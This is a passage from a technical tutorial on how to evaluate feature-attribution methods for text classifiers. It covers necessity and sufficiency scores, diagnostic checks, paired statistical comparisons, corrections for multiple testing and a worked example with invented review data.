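In hate speech detection, a label can naturally depend on two words together. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". In a good classifier, "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

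One study of hate speech classifiers gives every word a necessity score and a sufficiency score. It computes them by replacing random groups of words using a language model fine-tuned on neutral text, so that the replacements don't introduce new hate. For identity terms, the two scores corresponded to different faults, which adding them together would have hidden. High sufficiency pointed to classifiers that flag neutral mentions of a group, and low necessity to classifiers that flag abuse of objects or unprotected groups.

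Brain scans with several bleeds can give a classifier an OR, where any of several features is enough for the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines an image classifier that detects bleeding in such scans. The small regions that were enough to preserve the prediction contained one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, while the regions whose removal made the prediction uninformative contained parts of every bleed. On 20 scans, existing methods, including Integrated Gradients (IG) and GradientSHAP, often found small sufficient regions, but none found necessary ones. A search for regions that were both sufficient and necessary did find them, but they were larger.

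### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Soft-NS and Soft-NC are graded averages, so a method can earn part of the maximum on each. Causal analysis has a stricter measure that combines the two conditions. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, use it to compute attributions with a method called FANS. It asks two counterfactual questions about a chosen set of features:

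- Among cases where altering the chosen features changed the prediction, how often would it have stayed the same if the other features had been altered instead? This is the probability of necessity, PN.
- Among cases where altering the other features left the prediction unchanged, how often would altering the chosen features have changed it? This is the probability of sufficiency, PS.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is then:

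PNS = PN × P(chosen features altered, prediction changed) + PS × P(other features altered, prediction unchanged)

A simplified version of PNS, which always erases the selected words completely and considers no other texts, gives each single word in the two-word text a score of 0 under both OR and AND. Under OR, altering the word never changes the prediction, and under AND, altering the other word changes the prediction too. The pair gets a PNS of 1 in both models. PNS therefore identifies the complete set of relevant words, whereas the graded scores give a single word the maximum on one test and zero on the other.

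FANS counts a prediction as changed if it moves by more than a threshold, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 can count the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. It also samples other inputs that resemble the original on the chosen features. To explain why, Chen and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 only if x₁ − x₂ > 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), setting any one feature to zero leaves the output at 0, so an ordinary perturbation test gives the same result for x₁ and x₃. But x₁ can affect the output on nearby inputs, while x₃ never does. So a score of zero on one text doesn't show that the model ignores the word in every text.

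FANS produced both kinds of mixed result on graph data when one of its two parts was switched off. Chen and colleagues attribute one kind to incomplete feature sets, where removing the chosen features changes the prediction but keeping only them may change it too. They attribute the other to redundancy, where keeping the chosen features preserves the prediction but removing them may or may not change it. They tested FANS only on images and graphs, so its advantage over older methods may not extend to text.

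Papers use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for different measures. FANS treats the alteration as the cause and the changed prediction as the effect, so its probability of sufficiency (PS) resembles the necessity score for erasure, and its probability of necessity (PN) resembles the sufficiency score. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes another pair, P(prediction | feature) for sufficiency and P(feature | prediction) for necessity. If every review containing "superb" is classified as positive, but only 2% of the reviews classified as positive contain the word, sufficiency is 1 and necessity is 0.02. Kamp and colleagues cite the usual erasure definitions but reverse the labels, describing sufficiency as the change after removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the change after removing its context.

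### Patterns, explanations and checks

The same pattern in a results table can have several explanations. Each needs a check whose result would be different if another explanation were true.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High necessity, low sufficiency | The words work only together | Keep more top tokens one at a time and look for a sudden rise |
| | The erased text disrupts the model whatever is missing | Repeat with another way of erasing |
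| High sufficiency, low necessity | Other words carry the same evidence | Remove the similar words together and look for a sudden fall |
| | The test also removes words that oppose the prediction | Remove only tokens with positive scores |
| Both near random | The evidence is spread over many words | See whether every small random set has a similar effect |
| | The model hardly uses the text | Compare p(full) with p(zero) |
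| | The attribution scores are almost equal | Inspect their spread after conversion to the 0 to 1 range |
| | The sample is too small | Look at the width of the interval |
| | The method is poor | Try it on a model with planted clues |
| Below random | The signs are reversed or missing | Rerun with signed and with reversed scores |
| | Ties count as losses | Report ties separately |
| | The top tokens repeat one another | Remove duplicates from the rationale |
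| | The method picks the wrong words | Repeat on new texts and with another way of erasing |
| Ranking changes between models or datasets | Chance | Put an interval on the difference between methods |
| | The scores have different scales | Rank methods within each model before comparing models |
| | The datasets differ in content | Use matched texts |
| | The models work differently | Retrain each model with several random seeds |

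Before trying any of these, the experimenter should match the retained fraction across methods, because a difference there can imitate several of the patterns.

When evidence is spread evenly across words, a good attribution method can easily look like a failed one. If ten words each add 0.04 to the probability, keeping any one of them gives a sufficiency of 0.1, and removing any one gives a necessity of 0.1. If the text contains no other words, a perfect attribution scores no better than a random one. By contrast, if only two of the ten words matter and the model needs both, sufficiency stays at 0 until both are restored, then jumps to 1.

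*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) is a good example of ruling out explanations one by one. It compares BERT models that detect signs of dementia in speech transcripts. One model predicts the diagnosis by filling in a masked word in a prompt, and another uses an ordinary classifier output. The experiment uses IG to find the tokens that favour a dementia diagnosis. Adding back the top 50% should raise the model's probability of dementia. The insertion score was 0.122 for the ordinary classifier but −0.092 for the prompt-based model.

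Ranking tokens by absolute score gave a similar overall pattern, so the treatment of signs is probably not the cause. A third model with the same prompt but the ordinary output scored 0.123, so the prompt's wording alone can't be the cause either. The remaining possible causes are the masked-word prediction and the way IG handles it. According to the paper, 50% perturbations may also create unfamiliar inputs. The result needs repeating because the test set had only 48 transcripts.

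One way to detect a poor method is to replace the model's weights with random values and recompute the attributions. If the attributions barely change, they don't depend on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the weights and still pick the wrong words.

They also recommend a sequence of checks for when two methods disagree. The experimenter first confirms that both methods explain the same output at the same level, such as words or word pieces, and then compares their baselines and definitions of a missing token. The experimenter next reruns the methods with more samples or integration steps to measure the approximation error. If the methods still disagree after these checks, the disagreement is substantive.

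Edin and colleagues provide evidence about why rankings change between models. They rescaled each hard score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. On five datasets of longer texts, the correlation between rankings before and after rescaling was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 1.0 for models. The scale of the scores can therefore explain many changes in which model looks most faithful, but few changes in which method does.

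Results can differ between datasets because the texts differ. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty noted that their datasets in different languages also had different content, so they added a control with translated texts. They then limited their claim to a joint effect of model, language, dataset and perturbation, and declined to rank the languages.

A token ranking can also be unstable when neighbouring words carry similar evidence. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of a language model with slightly altered weights and scored tokens by the attention they received. Of 59 pairs of adjacent tokens, 88% swapped order more than 10% of the time, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped half the time. When the copies differed through fine-tuning instead, only 14.5% of pairs were this unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The results concern the order of tokens, but a one-word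 rationale could change for the same reason.

### Repeated masks and paired comparisons

Soft scores vary for two separate reasons, the choice of texts and the choice of random masks. If the true difference between two methods has a standard deviation of s across texts, and one mask adds noise with a standard deviation of m, then the standard error for n texts with K masks each is:

SE = √[(s² + m²/K) / n]

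With 200 texts, s = 0.20 and m = 0.30, one mask per text gives a standard error of 0.025. Ten masks per text reduce it to 0.016, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.014. Beyond about ten masks per text, adding texts would reduce the error far more than adding masks.

The 2,000 results from ten masks are not independent, and treating them as if they were gives a standard error of 0.008, half the correct value. *evalci* (2026) cites a similar problem in ordinary language model evaluations, where accounting for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple the standard error. The simplest remedy is to average the results across masks for each text and analyse those averages.

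Comparing methods on the same texts also makes the estimated difference more precise. Some texts are easier than others for every method, and subtracting the two scores on each text removes this shared variation. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8 across texts. With 200 texts per method, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.011 if both methods are scored on the same texts and 0.025 if they are scored on separate samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever models are compared, and the same reasoning applies to attribution methods.

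An experimenter can reduce the noise further by using the same random numbers for both methods. For each token or embedding number, the experimenter draws one value between 0 and 1, and each method keeps the item if that value is below the method's retention probability for it. Two similar attributions will then produce similar masks, and more of the difference between their scores will come from the attributions themselves.

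To get a 95% confidence interval for the average difference, one can resample whole texts with replacement many times, recompute the average difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. All the masks for a text must stay together in the resampling, as must all the predictions from one generated answer.

### 288 tests at once

A table comparing eight methods on six models and three datasets, with two scores, has 288 cells. If every method were exactly as good as random, about 14 cells would still be significant at the 5% level, and roughly seven of those would favour the methods. A few significant cells in a large table are therefore weak evidence that the methods differ from random.

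The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each cell would need a p-value below 0.05/288, or about 0.00017. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. With a 5% limit and 288 tests, it counts the k smallest p-values as significant if the largest of them is at most 0.05 × k/288.

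The cells are not independent, because methods share the same texts and often the same random baseline. An unusually low random score can make all eight methods look good at once, so false positives tend to occur together. Chance can also produce wins. The table has 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, so eight equally good methods would each come first in 4.5 of them on average.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two controls from outside attribution research that would suit these comparisons. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no effect to find. For attribution, this would mean comparing two sets of random attributions. If many more than 5% of such comparisons come out significant, the analysis is faulty. The second is a positive control with a known effect, such as a planted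 clue that any useful method should find.

### Not better than random, or equal to random?

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a large one. To show that a method is practically equal to random, a researcher needs a margin, fixed in advance, below which a difference doesn't matter. If the margin is 0.05, the usual test requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. (A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% test on each side.)

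An interval from −0.08 to 0.12 shows neither that the method beats random nor that the two are practically equal, while one from −0.02 to 0.03 shows that they are practically equal. An interval from 0.01 to 0.03 shows that the method beats random, but by too little to matter.

Small samples rarely show whether two methods differ. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference d with a 5% test requires about 7.85 × (SD/d)² texts, where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With an SD of 0.30, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 280 texts. The smallest set of LongRA prompts in the *ReAGent* comparison had 37, which with the same SD would reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more. Failing to find a difference on such a set would not show that a method is "no better than random".

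### From raw scores to a verdict

Here are invented results for methods A and B on eight reviews. Every attribution has the same retained fraction, each score is an average over 20 masks, and the random columns show averages over many random attributions.

| Review | Necessity: random | Necessity: A | Necessity: B | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
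| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.650 |

The review-by-review differences don't support the conclusion that A is better at sufficiency (0.650 on average) than at necessity (0.575), or that B is better than A. Both seem true if we look only at the averages.

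For A's necessity, the differences from random are 0.25, 0.15, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25. They average 0.200, with a standard deviation of 0.093 and a standard error of 0.093/√8 = 0.033. For eight reviews, a 95% interval extends 2.365 standard errors, or 0.077, on each side of the mean. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Comparison | Average difference | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
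|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, A minus random | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Necessity, B minus random | 0.225 | 0.134 | 0.11 to 0.34 |
| Necessity, B minus A | 0.025 | 0.080 | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| Sufficiency, A minus random | 0.025 | 0.154 | −0.10 to 0.15 |

Both methods beat random on necessity, but the data don't show which is better. It is unclear whether A differs from random on sufficiency. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.13, which extends beyond the equivalence margin of ±0.05, so the data don't show that they are equal either. If the true difference were zero and the spread stayed the same, roughly 80 reviews would be needed for an 80% chance of showing equality within that margin.

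Nobody has shown that A's sufficiency is low, so it would be premature to look for an AND-type interaction to explain it. If more reviews confirmed the pattern, a sensible next check would be to keep the top tokens one at a time.

Whether a result counts as significant also depends on the number of tests in the wider study. A's necessity result has a p-value of about 0.0005. As one of 288 tests, it would fail the Bonferroni correction. It would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least two other results had p-values as small.

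### What a comparison should report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies covers the explained output, the baseline, the number of samples, the random seeds and the treatment of signs, among other items. A comparison based on soft scores should also report:

- the exact formulas, including any clipping, and whether high or low values are good
- how each method's scores became probabilities, and the retained fraction that resulted
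- necessity and sufficiency separately for each model and dataset, before any summing or averaging
- the raw scores of the random baseline, as well as any ratios or logarithms of ratios
- the number of texts, the number of masks per text, and which texts the researchers excluded
- paired differences with intervals that treat each text as one unit
- the number of tests, the correction for multiple testing, and the margin for calling two results equal
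- results from a second way of erasing tokens
- the settings tried for every method, including the older ones
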